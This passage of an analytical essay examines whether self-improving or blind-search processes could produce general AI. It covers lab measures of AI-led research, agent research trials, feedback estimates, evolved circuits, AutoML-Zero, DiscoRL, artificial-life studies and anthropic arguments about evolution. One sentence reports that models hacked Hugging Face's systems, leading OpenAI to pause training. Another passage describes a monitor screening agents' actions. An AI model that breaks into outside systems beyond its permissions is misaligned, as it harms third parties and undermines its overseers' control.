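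They find that the strength of self-improvement depends on how reliable the evaluator is. It is strongest with formal proof checkers and weakest when a model simply assesses itself. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Newer systems have therefore gone back to outside checks, which Chen and colleagues describe as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". (Their sample says little about the most advanced work, since AI companies publish only part of what they do.)

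People had to change the objective of the loop that designed the BLOOM processor when progress stalled, but nobody could do that in the loop-first scenario. A program that evolves to fix software faults may become extremely good at it without learning to plan a business.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish measures of the share of their research that machines do. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

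Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), on which "leads" means AL4. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3. At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use by itself. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level, which is the only one that would satisfy the first premise.

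The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. It concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had already reviewed the company's February risk report. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also thought the report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

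Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the true limit is higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing more of the code. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks their actions first, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

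In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI also said that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so people still decide whether this process continues.

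Like the chip-design projects, all of this is guided work.

### Research without a score to improve

Agents have done best on tasks that a program can check. Anthropic notes that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark, and that 15 months later they had mastered the whole benchmark. Original research is harder to test, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

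In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credits for experiments and access to the web. It could not look up the findings because they were not online yet. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

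The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had started with ideas much like the human researchers', then dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

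Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. A repeat of one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results, but stronger models have appeared since. The failures still matter because a self-sustaining cycle needs agents that recognise when a method is exhausted and find another, and these agents kept going in directions that weren't working.

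Kirgis and colleagues didn't try to measure whether AI speeds up AI research overall. Agents that can't do original research might still speed it up by saving researchers a lot of time.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this effect. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. They calculated that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use.

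The feedback is therefore about 0.6 times as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. In a simple version of the model, each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, which makes progress two and a half times as fast as it would be with no feedback. But progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their inputs are also very uncertain. One is the returns parameter r, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. AI algorithms become 3, 3.5 or 10 times as efficient each year, depending on the published estimate. If research effort grows 3.3-fold a year, as the total stock of AI chips does, r is 0.9, 1.05 or 1.9, so the choice of estimate alone can put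 r on either side of 1. There are no public figures for how much computation the companies use to run AI researchers.

They also point out that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become much better at the skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a clear score, without becoming much better at anything else. The cycle would then keep speeding up with little effect on the economy. A narrow acceleration would help the loop-first scenario in one respect, because it could make the search much more efficient while containing no general intelligence, as the first premise requires. The search would still have to find general intelligence by itself.

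### Forethought's case for software alone

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number and quality of chips stayed fixed. In its simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

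If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. When later doublings follow the same pattern, r is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second.

To find out which case is more realistic, Forethought collected estimates of r from several kinds of software:

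| Software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure, which is the roughest, comes from comparing an efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of around 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought then raises its estimate of r to about 1 to 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run.

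The main objection is that all of this progress happened while computers were getting faster. Researchers test new algorithms with experiments that use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. With a fixed number of chips, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

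Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments use less computation, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Forethought also gives a reason to expect worse returns than in the past. Each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms that had been impractical, and they could make the easy improvements first. With fixed chips, those easy improvements would run out. Weighing all this, Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2.

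Training time is another obstacle, since a large model can take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger, measured by computation, in a third of the time.

The range from 0.5 to 2 leaves the question open. Like Forethought's hardware argument, this one follows Good's order, because it starts with AI that can already replace human researchers.

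### What a blind improver would have to do

Language models proposed the changes in every system in this section, so none of these systems improved software blindly. Other projects have searched for learning rules with much less guidance, but they didn't rewrite whole research agents.

Guidance seems to matter a great deal for programs of this size. About one in 14 of the rewrites proposed in the main AIDE² run was worth keeping. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half the children could no longer edit code, even though a language model had designed each change. Random changes to ordinary code would do far worse, because a single misplaced character often stops a program from running. None of the comparisons above replaced the language model with random changes, so we can't tell from them how far selection could get without it.

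AIDE² took about two hours on average to make and grade each rewrite. If one random rewrite in a million were an improvement, finding one at that speed would take more than 200 years. Most random rewrites would crash at once and take almost no time to reject, so the real wait could be much shorter. The slowest to reject would be those that run normally but prove no better than the previous version after a full set of tests.

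## What blind search has found, and what it was given

Blind search has produced working circuits, learning algorithms and programs that copy themselves, but only after people gave it better material than ordinary program code. Whether these results support the third premise, that blind search could find general intelligence, depends on how much of each result the search found and how much people had already supplied.

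### Degrees of blindness

Search methods differ in how much knowledge shapes their proposals. This table runs from the least to the most.

| Method | What shapes the next proposal | What comes back from each test |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration of programs | A fixed order | Whether the program solved the problem |
| Random mutation with selection | Which candidates have scored best so far | One score |
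| Gradient descent | The slope of the loss | One slope for every weight |
| Mutation by a language model, as in AlphaEvolve | Patterns in human text and code, plus earlier attempts | Scores and often error messages |
| Human design | A person's understanding of the problem | Whatever the person can work out from the result |

The standard example of enumeration is Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. The search runs every possible program in rounds and gives shorter programs more time. In round 10, a 3-bit program runs for 2^7 = 128 steps, a 9-bit program for two steps and a 10-bit program for one. Each time limit doubles in the next round. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in t steps, the whole search takes at most a few times 2^ℓ × t steps.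 (This assumes a code in which no program is the beginning of another.)

In one sense Levin search is close to the best possible method, because it takes only a constant number of times longer than the fastest program, however large the numbers to factor become. But the constant is about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of that program in bits. If the program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes a few billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. If it needs the same number of steps but is 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word, a machine running 10^15 steps per second would need tens of billions of years.

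Levin search also makes no use of near misses. If a program gets 99 out of 100 answers right, that doesn't affect which program runs next. Mutation with selection would keep that program and try small changes to it.

Even a blind search depends on choices that people make beforehand. If the programming language includes a three-bit instruction that sorts a list, a blind search for a sorting program succeeds almost at once, because whoever designed the language built in the knowledge of how to sort.

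### Credit for partial answers

People can also put knowledge into the score. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a well-known example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), using the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each either one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible lines. At a billion random guesses a second, hitting the right one would take around 4 × 10^23 years.

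The method from the switch puzzle, which here changes one random character at a time and undoes any change that lowers the number of matches, gets the whole line right after about 3,000 tries on average. (Dawkins's own program bred many imperfect copies of a line and kept the closest match, which took a few dozen generations.)

A program can count matching characters only if it already has the target line. The line contains about 133 bits of information, all of which were in the scoring rule, so the search was fast but found nothing its author didn't already know. Dawkins pointed out that the example is misleading in this way, since natural selection has no distant target.

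Many useful scores, such as the distance a robot walks, don't specify how to solve the problem. But they still have to reward early attempts that are only slightly better than useless.

In an experiment with Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs, a complex function evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded. Richard Lenski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2003 that they gave programs extra processing time for carrying out any of nine logic functions. The hardest, "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit and identifies where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where only "equals" was rewarded, it never evolved.

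Nobody had written the "equals" program into the score, so finding it was more of a discovery than finding the line from *Hamlet*. But the researchers had chosen eight easier functions that could serve as steps towards it, because they already knew how simple logic functions combine into harder ones. Nobody has an equally reliable list of steps towards general intelligence.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

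David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known general results about search in 1997. Their no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when one averages over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. (The comparison counts only tests of new candidates, so a method gets no penalty for testing the same one twice.)

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. If a search tests A and gets 1, four of those sets are still possible. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does C. A's score therefore gives no information about B's or C's. The same reasoning works for a billion candidates. On average over all possible scores, a method that moves towards better candidates does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

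So no method is best for every problem. If mutation with selection beats random guessing on some problems, it must do worse on others.

Blind search can still succeed in practice. In nearly all possible ways to assign scores, similar candidates have unrelated scores, as if each had been set by rolling dice. Real problems are rarely like that. If one leg of a robot becomes 1% longer, the robot will probably walk about as far as before. Mutation with selection benefits from this regularity, because a small change to a good candidate is more likely to be good than a random candidate is. Levin search relies on a different regularity, that useful answers often have short programs.

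The theorems do imply that any advantage over guessing comes from a match between the method and the problem. Sometimes the physical world provides this match, and sometimes a person does by representing the candidates so that small changes have small effects, for example in a programming language designed for mutation.

### A circuit that nobody designed

One of the strongest results for blind search comes from a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

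The circuit had to fit into 100 cells in the corner of an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire. Each cell could carry out a simple logic function and connect to its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit. It had no clock for timing the tones. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

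Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two different tones and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To produce the other 49, the algorithm favored high-scoring parents and made an average of 2.7 random mutations in each new string.

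No circuit in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. After about 4,100, the output had no visible errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. The run tested about 250,000 of the roughly 10^542 possible circuits.

Thompson then tried to find out how the final circuit worked. Holding the outputs of most cells constant made no difference, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they might act on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Thompson could not fully explain the circuit his search had found, even though only 32 of its cells mattered.

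The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly within the 10°C temperature range of the run but made errors outside it. In another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson gave the search no method for telling tones apart, so the search found one itself. But he had to change how circuits were scored. Earlier experiments, which scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. He also had to calibrate the new score so that circuits that merely copied their input got zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on them.

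Research of this kind then stalled. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) blame the manufacturer, which stopped making the only suitable chip. Other researchers have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues revived the method on a newer chip, but had to narrow the search greatly. Fully configuring the 96 logic blocks they used takes 82,944 bits, so they allowed only connections between neighbours, at most two inputs per block and one simple logic function. They also started from a circuit that already scored above zero, which usually took a few dozen random tries to find.

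Using 50 circuits over 100 generations, they evolved one circuit with a strongly varying output voltage and another that pulsed at a target rate, though its rate drifted by up to 100 Hz. These results are more modest than the tone circuit, which was evolved nearly 25 years earlier. Loading each design took about 3.5 seconds, which supports the complaint about slow tests. They couldn't easily share the work among several chips, because chips of the same model behave differently. The same simple oscillator ran at frequencies from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz across four of them. Searching in software avoids both problems, but it can't find effects that the simulation leaves out.

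### Learning algorithms from basic mathematics

General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so searches for learning algorithms are more relevant than searches for circuits. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) searched for programs that learn from examples. Each program had three parts. Setup ran once at the start, Predict gave an answer for an example, and Learn changed the program's memory after receiving the correct answer.

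In the main experiments, all three parts started empty. In each cycle, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, mutated the copy and removed the oldest program in the population. A mutation could add or delete an instruction, replace a whole part with random instructions, or change what an instruction read or wrote. The instructions were basic operations on numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). The researchers left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

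Good programs were as rare as one in 10^12 for some simple tasks. For fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard method, even when the researchers allowed only the necessary operations and fixed each part at the right length. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

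The project's most famous result is the rediscovery of backpropagation, the method for calculating the slopes that gradient descent needs in a network with several layers. To see whether evolution could find it, Real and colleagues used small two-layer networks with random weights, called teachers, to produce examples. When all the examples came from one teacher, the search evolved a program with that teacher's weights written into it. Stored weights no longer worked with, say, 100 teachers, and the search found a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

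However, this run used only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and each part of the program had the same length as in a known solution. The final program's Predict and Learn parts contain 11 instructions, each using a different operation. Choosing 11 operations in order from a list of 58, the number available in a later experiment, allows about 90 million times as many sequences as choosing from a list of 11. (The longer list would also allow more correct programs, so the task wouldn't become 90 million times as hard.) One of the 11 operations outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, which is the slope that backpropagation needs for this kind of network. The search still had to put the operations in the right order, but people had already chosen which ones it could use.

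The later experiment is better evidence. Real and colleagues gave the search 58 operations for Predict and Learn, let the length of each part vary, and replaced the teachers with small photographs. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and ships. The search ran as 10,000 parallel processes. If it lasted the usual five days, it tested around 10^13 programs or more.

In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple, human-designed two-layer network. After the researchers tuned both, the best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly and the network 82.22%. The program added noise to the images, multiplied parts of the input together, calculated the correct gradients, rescaled them to a standard size, and added up its weights from every stage of training. People had already invented versions of all these techniques, but nobody had chosen the operations available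 to the search with them in mind.

The number of training examples also affected what evolved. In further experiments, Real and colleagues started from the rediscovered network and gave it only 80 examples. In 8 of 30 runs, the search found a way of adding noise that helps when examples are scarce. With 800 examples, it found this in none of 30 runs.

Real and colleagues acknowledge that their choices still limited what the search could find. The programs had no loops, so a network with ten layers would have required ten separate discoveries. They also handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that compare examples in a batch. After the search, an evolved program might calculate a setting from numbers that happened to give a good value on the original tasks. To use the program on new data, a person had to notice this and replace the calculation with a tunable setting.

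### A learning rule without an equation

Gradient descent produced a more powerful result. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Nature* on DiscoRL, a system that discovers rules for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. People normally write such a rule as an equation for how the program should change after each experience. DiscoRL replaces part of this equation with a neural network called the meta-network.

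The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is useless. Many programs play different video games and learn by that rule. DiscoRL then uses gradient descent to adjust the meta-network's weights so that the programs learn better.

Oh and colleagues trained a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it, unchanged, on two other collections of games. They then trained a second rule on 103 environments and tested both rules on games they hadn't used to train either. The rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, and they improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. These results are stronger evidence of general usefulness than AutoML-Zero's two-percentage-point advantage over a simple network.

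It is also weaker evidence about blind search with mutation. The method requires gradients, so the learning rule must take a form in which small changes have smooth, measurable effects. People designed that form and the programs that use the rule, and they took the games and their rewards from existing benchmarks. A completely different kind of learning might not fit into the meta-network.

One part of the rule was more open, because the programs made extra predictions and nobody decided in advance what these should be about. Oh and colleagues could partly explain the rule, but only by studying it after the search had produced it. They found that some of the extra predictions predicted large rewards or how varied a program's future actions would be.

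### Worlds without a score

In some experiments, programs evolve without being scored. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a system in which programs competed for computer memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first one, a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and the system introduced random errors. Soon parasites of 45 instructions appeared. They were too short to contain the code for copying, so they used their neighbours' code. Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites.

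Nobody had planned the parasites or rewarded them. But Ray had written the first self-copying program, and he had designed Tierra's language so that mutated programs would often still work. Later changes mostly made programs shorter or faster at copying, as one would expect in a world where only copying matters, since shorter programs take less time to copy.

Researchers disagree about whether novelty always runs out in such worlds. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared Echo, an artificial world by the computer scientist John Holland, with the fossil record. They measured adaptive activity by how many new components persisted for longer than they would have by chance. It kept growing in the fossil record but levelled off in Echo. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that it also kept growing in another artificial world, Geb. However, the measure counts components regardless of what they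 do, so it can keep growing without a world's inhabitants becoming much more capable.

Perhaps these worlds were too small. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size with up to about 60,000 simulated animals, or agents. Each agent had its own small neural network and lived on a grid of up to a million cells. It needed water, energy and "biomass", a material it had to collect before it could reproduce. Its offspring received a slightly mutated copy of its network. The agents received no reward, and their networks never changed during their lives.

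One of the worlds was a beach. Agents that could sense only their own condition and the contents of their own cell often wandered onto land, failed to find their way back to water and died. Their biomass stayed where they fell. In one run, this moved nearly all the biomass onto land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

In other runs, the agents also had a compass. In a typical run, after about 150,000 steps, some agents began to walk inland, collect the biomass of the dead and return to the water. They soon cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps. This behaviour evolved in all four runs at every grid size from 256 × 256 upwards, but less reliably in smaller worlds, where populations died out more often. In the institute's own account of the study, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), its leader, Aaron Walsman,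 explains that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population.

Terrain also mattered. Compass users learned to collect biomass inland in all four runs on an island, where an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water. They did so in only two of four runs around a lake, where no such simple rule works.

In another world, some agents could see the cells around them. They moved less, ate more and killed their target in about 75% of attacks. Agents without vision sometimes had high kill rates too, perhaps because they formed dense crowds, so vision may not explain all of the difference.

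These results show that useful behaviour can evolve without a reward, and that it does so more reliably in larger worlds. They don't show that size alone leads to intelligence. The agents had no memory and could not learn during their lives, so general intelligence could not have appeared however large the grid was. Bejjani and colleagues hope that richer worlds will produce increasingly intelligent agents. According to John, Walsman isn't trying to provide a new way to build AI soon, and says nobody knows what it would take to evolve something like an octopus or a bird.

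### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The research proposal closest to the third premise is *AI-GAs* (2019), by the computer scientist Jeff Clune. He argues for an AI-generating algorithm, which would start from something simple and produce general AI largely by itself. In the alternative, which he calls the manual approach, researchers must discover each component of intelligence and then combine dozens or hundreds of them. He thinks combining them would be extremely difficult because a component that works well with some may fail with others.

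Clune's algorithm would have three parts:

- a search for architectures, the ways in which a neural network's units connect
- a search for learning algorithms, as in AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL
- a process that creates environments for the resulting programs to learn in

Clune considers the automatic creation of environments the hardest and least researched part. An early attempt by Clune and colleagues, POET, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It alters the courses slightly, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and tries walkers out on one another's courses. Some walkers mastered courses that the same training method could not master from scratch. This resembles the Avida result, except that POET found the intermediate steps automatically. But people had decided what a course could contain, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so running POET longer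 would never produce a course that required an unrelated ability such as language.

Clune gives two main reasons to expect success. One is that natural selection has already produced general intelligence. The other is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. For example, researchers spent decades writing programs that detected edges and textures in images, but since about 2012 neural networks that learn such features have done better.

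The history of computer vision supports automation more than it supports blind search, because vision networks learned by gradient descent from large collections of images that people had labelled. Clune's proposal doesn't require blind search, since each part could use gradient descent or any other method. He also helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model writes the changes. So an AI-generating algorithm could succeed without confirming the third premise.

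Clune accepts that natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation and that researchers would have to find shortcuts. They might also have to provide some of the materials, such as the types of artificial neuron. He thinks, with a great deal of uncertainty, that an AI-generating algorithm is more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first. He also expects that people would probably not understand how the resulting machine worked. If he is right on both points, general intelligence could arrive before anyone can explain it, which is the fourth premise.

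### What people supplied

| Result | Building blocks | Environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | 100 reconfigurable cells on a real chip | Two tones and ordinary room conditions | Difference in average voltage, after a pass/fail score had failed |
| Backpropagation in AutoML-Zero | Only the operations that a two-layer network uses | Examples from two-layer networks | Prediction error |
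| Image classifier in AutoML-Zero | 58 basic operations, without loops | Labelled photographs | Accuracy |
| DiscoRL | A neural network that takes the place of a written learning rule | 57 or 103 games | The games' rewards |
| Tierra | A mutation-tolerant language and the first self-copying program | Limited memory and processing time | None |
| "Equals" in Avida | Self-copying programs and simple instructions | Limited space and streams of numbers | Extra processing time for nine logic functions |
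| Kempner study | Small networks without memory, a fixed list of actions, and sensors | Terrain, water, energy and biomass | None |

AutoML-Zero could find backpropagation largely because the researchers knew the answer and supplied the operations it needed. The search contributed more to the image classifier. For that, the researchers chose general operations, and the search found several techniques that people had taken years to develop. But they also chose operations on vectors and matrices, which people had already found to work well for learning algorithms. Someone who knew nothing about machine learning might have chosen a much worse set.

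Of the searches described here, the one that produced the tone circuit used the least prior knowledge of the solution. Thompson knew what the output should be but not how to produce it, and the search used physical effects that a designer would have tried to avoid. It is the best example here of a search that found something its author did not understand, but it is a narrow one, since telling two tones apart requires no learning.

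A search without a score still depends on human choices. In the Kempner study, the researchers decided whether the agents had a compass, and this largely determined whether the agents could survive on what they found in their environment. The researchers also made reproduction a single action, whereas a program in Tierra needs working code to copy itself.

None of this rules out the scenario, which allows people to write the original search and test before they leave. But they would have to do so without first understanding general intelligence. The tone circuit suggests that a person can score a behaviour without knowing what produces it. General intelligence is a much broader behaviour, though, and the score would have to reward programs that were still very far from having it. A test of conversation or mathematical proof would give nearly every random program zero, as the reward for "equals"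 alone did in Avida. Easier tests could reward these early programs, but the people writing them would have to guess which simple abilities lead to general intelligence and which only make programs good at simple tests.

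## The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human beings without anyone choosing its building blocks, environment or measure of success. It is the only blind process known to have produced general intelligence, so it is the best evidence for the third premise. The strength of that evidence depends on what one infers from it and on how much luck was involved in intelligence evolving on Earth.

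### Two conclusions from one success

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He reasoned that if a device exists in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult for our technology. He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

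Moravec also explained how evolution could produce something so complicated. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a process that builds small units first and then combines them has far fewer to test. The 100-switch puzzle has about 10^30 possible settings, but ten groups of ten switches have only about 1,000 each, or 10,000 in all. Moravec thought life developed this way, from amino acids through proteins and cells to animals. Building in stages works only if each group is useful before the others are ready, as the simpler logic functions were in the Avida experiment.

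The best-known version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

He concludes that people will produce AI before long (within centuries) unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. His reason for the second premise is that people have some foresight and evolution had none, so people should get the same result much faster.

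Chalmers accepts that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky then has to deny the first premise. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't show how lucky evolution was.

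The most careful analysis is *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It separates two arguments that both start from the claim that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that such a problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably solve it before long. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection within a human timescale, so evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level intelligence.

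Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports the scenario in which self-sustaining improvement produces AI before general intelligence is understood, because engineers' success wouldn't show that a blind search could also succeed. In Moravec's own example, people learned to fly by building engines and testing wings, not by breeding flying machines from random parts.

The argument about engineers also depends on evidence from outside biology. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it assumes engineers are good at this kind of problem. If they were good enough, they could solve even problems that had been extremely difficult for evolution, and the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, doubts that the field's ideas would be adequate even with a billion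 times more computing power. It also suggests that the computers of the time might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. If so, the field lacked understanding, which a blind search does not need.

### Why success on Earth proves so little

Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use for an extreme case. In a large enough universe it would still appear somewhere, and the people there would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet. People in a universe where evolution nearly always produces intelligence would find the same thing, so neither group could tell from this finding which kind of universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers exist.

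In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Civilisations can exist on planets without sonar, so if sonar were hard to evolve, most civilisations would find none on their planets. Finding it on Earth is therefore evidence that it evolves easily. If you initially thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations have sonar, finding it on Earth should make you think 100% is a hundred times as likely as 1%.

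The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, or for anything else our evolution required. Life, complex cells and nerve cells could each have arisen through a freak event, and every civilisation that depended on them would still find them in its past.

### Two rules for reasoning about your own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. There are two leading rules:

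- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. (People usually combine it with self-sampling.)

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you learned this. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely. Under SIA, tails started out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that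 you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

To apply the rules to evolution, suppose the universe has 10^24 suitable planets. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on half of them, which makes 5 × 10^23 civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 10^12, which makes 10^12 civilisations. Assume that all civilisations are the same size, that every suitable planet has conscious animals, and that animals far outnumber people. You initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

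| Rule | What differs between the hypotheses | Resulting odds, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with only members of civilisations in the reference class | Nothing, since all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, with all conscious animals in the reference class | The share who belong to a civilisation is 500 billion times larger if evolution is easy | 500 billion to 1 |
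| SIA | The number of people is 500 billion times larger if evolution is easy | 500 billion to 1 |

The choice of reference class matters because it determines what else you might have been. On the hard hypothesis, being a person is a remarkable coincidence if you might have been an animal on a planet without a civilisation, but not if you could only have been a member of some civilisation. There is no agreed way to choose the class. For his own calculations, Shulman treats Earth as typical of planets with civilisations, not of planets in general. With SIA the choice hardly matters, because a wider class contains more observers but makes our own experience less typical, and the two effects cancel out.

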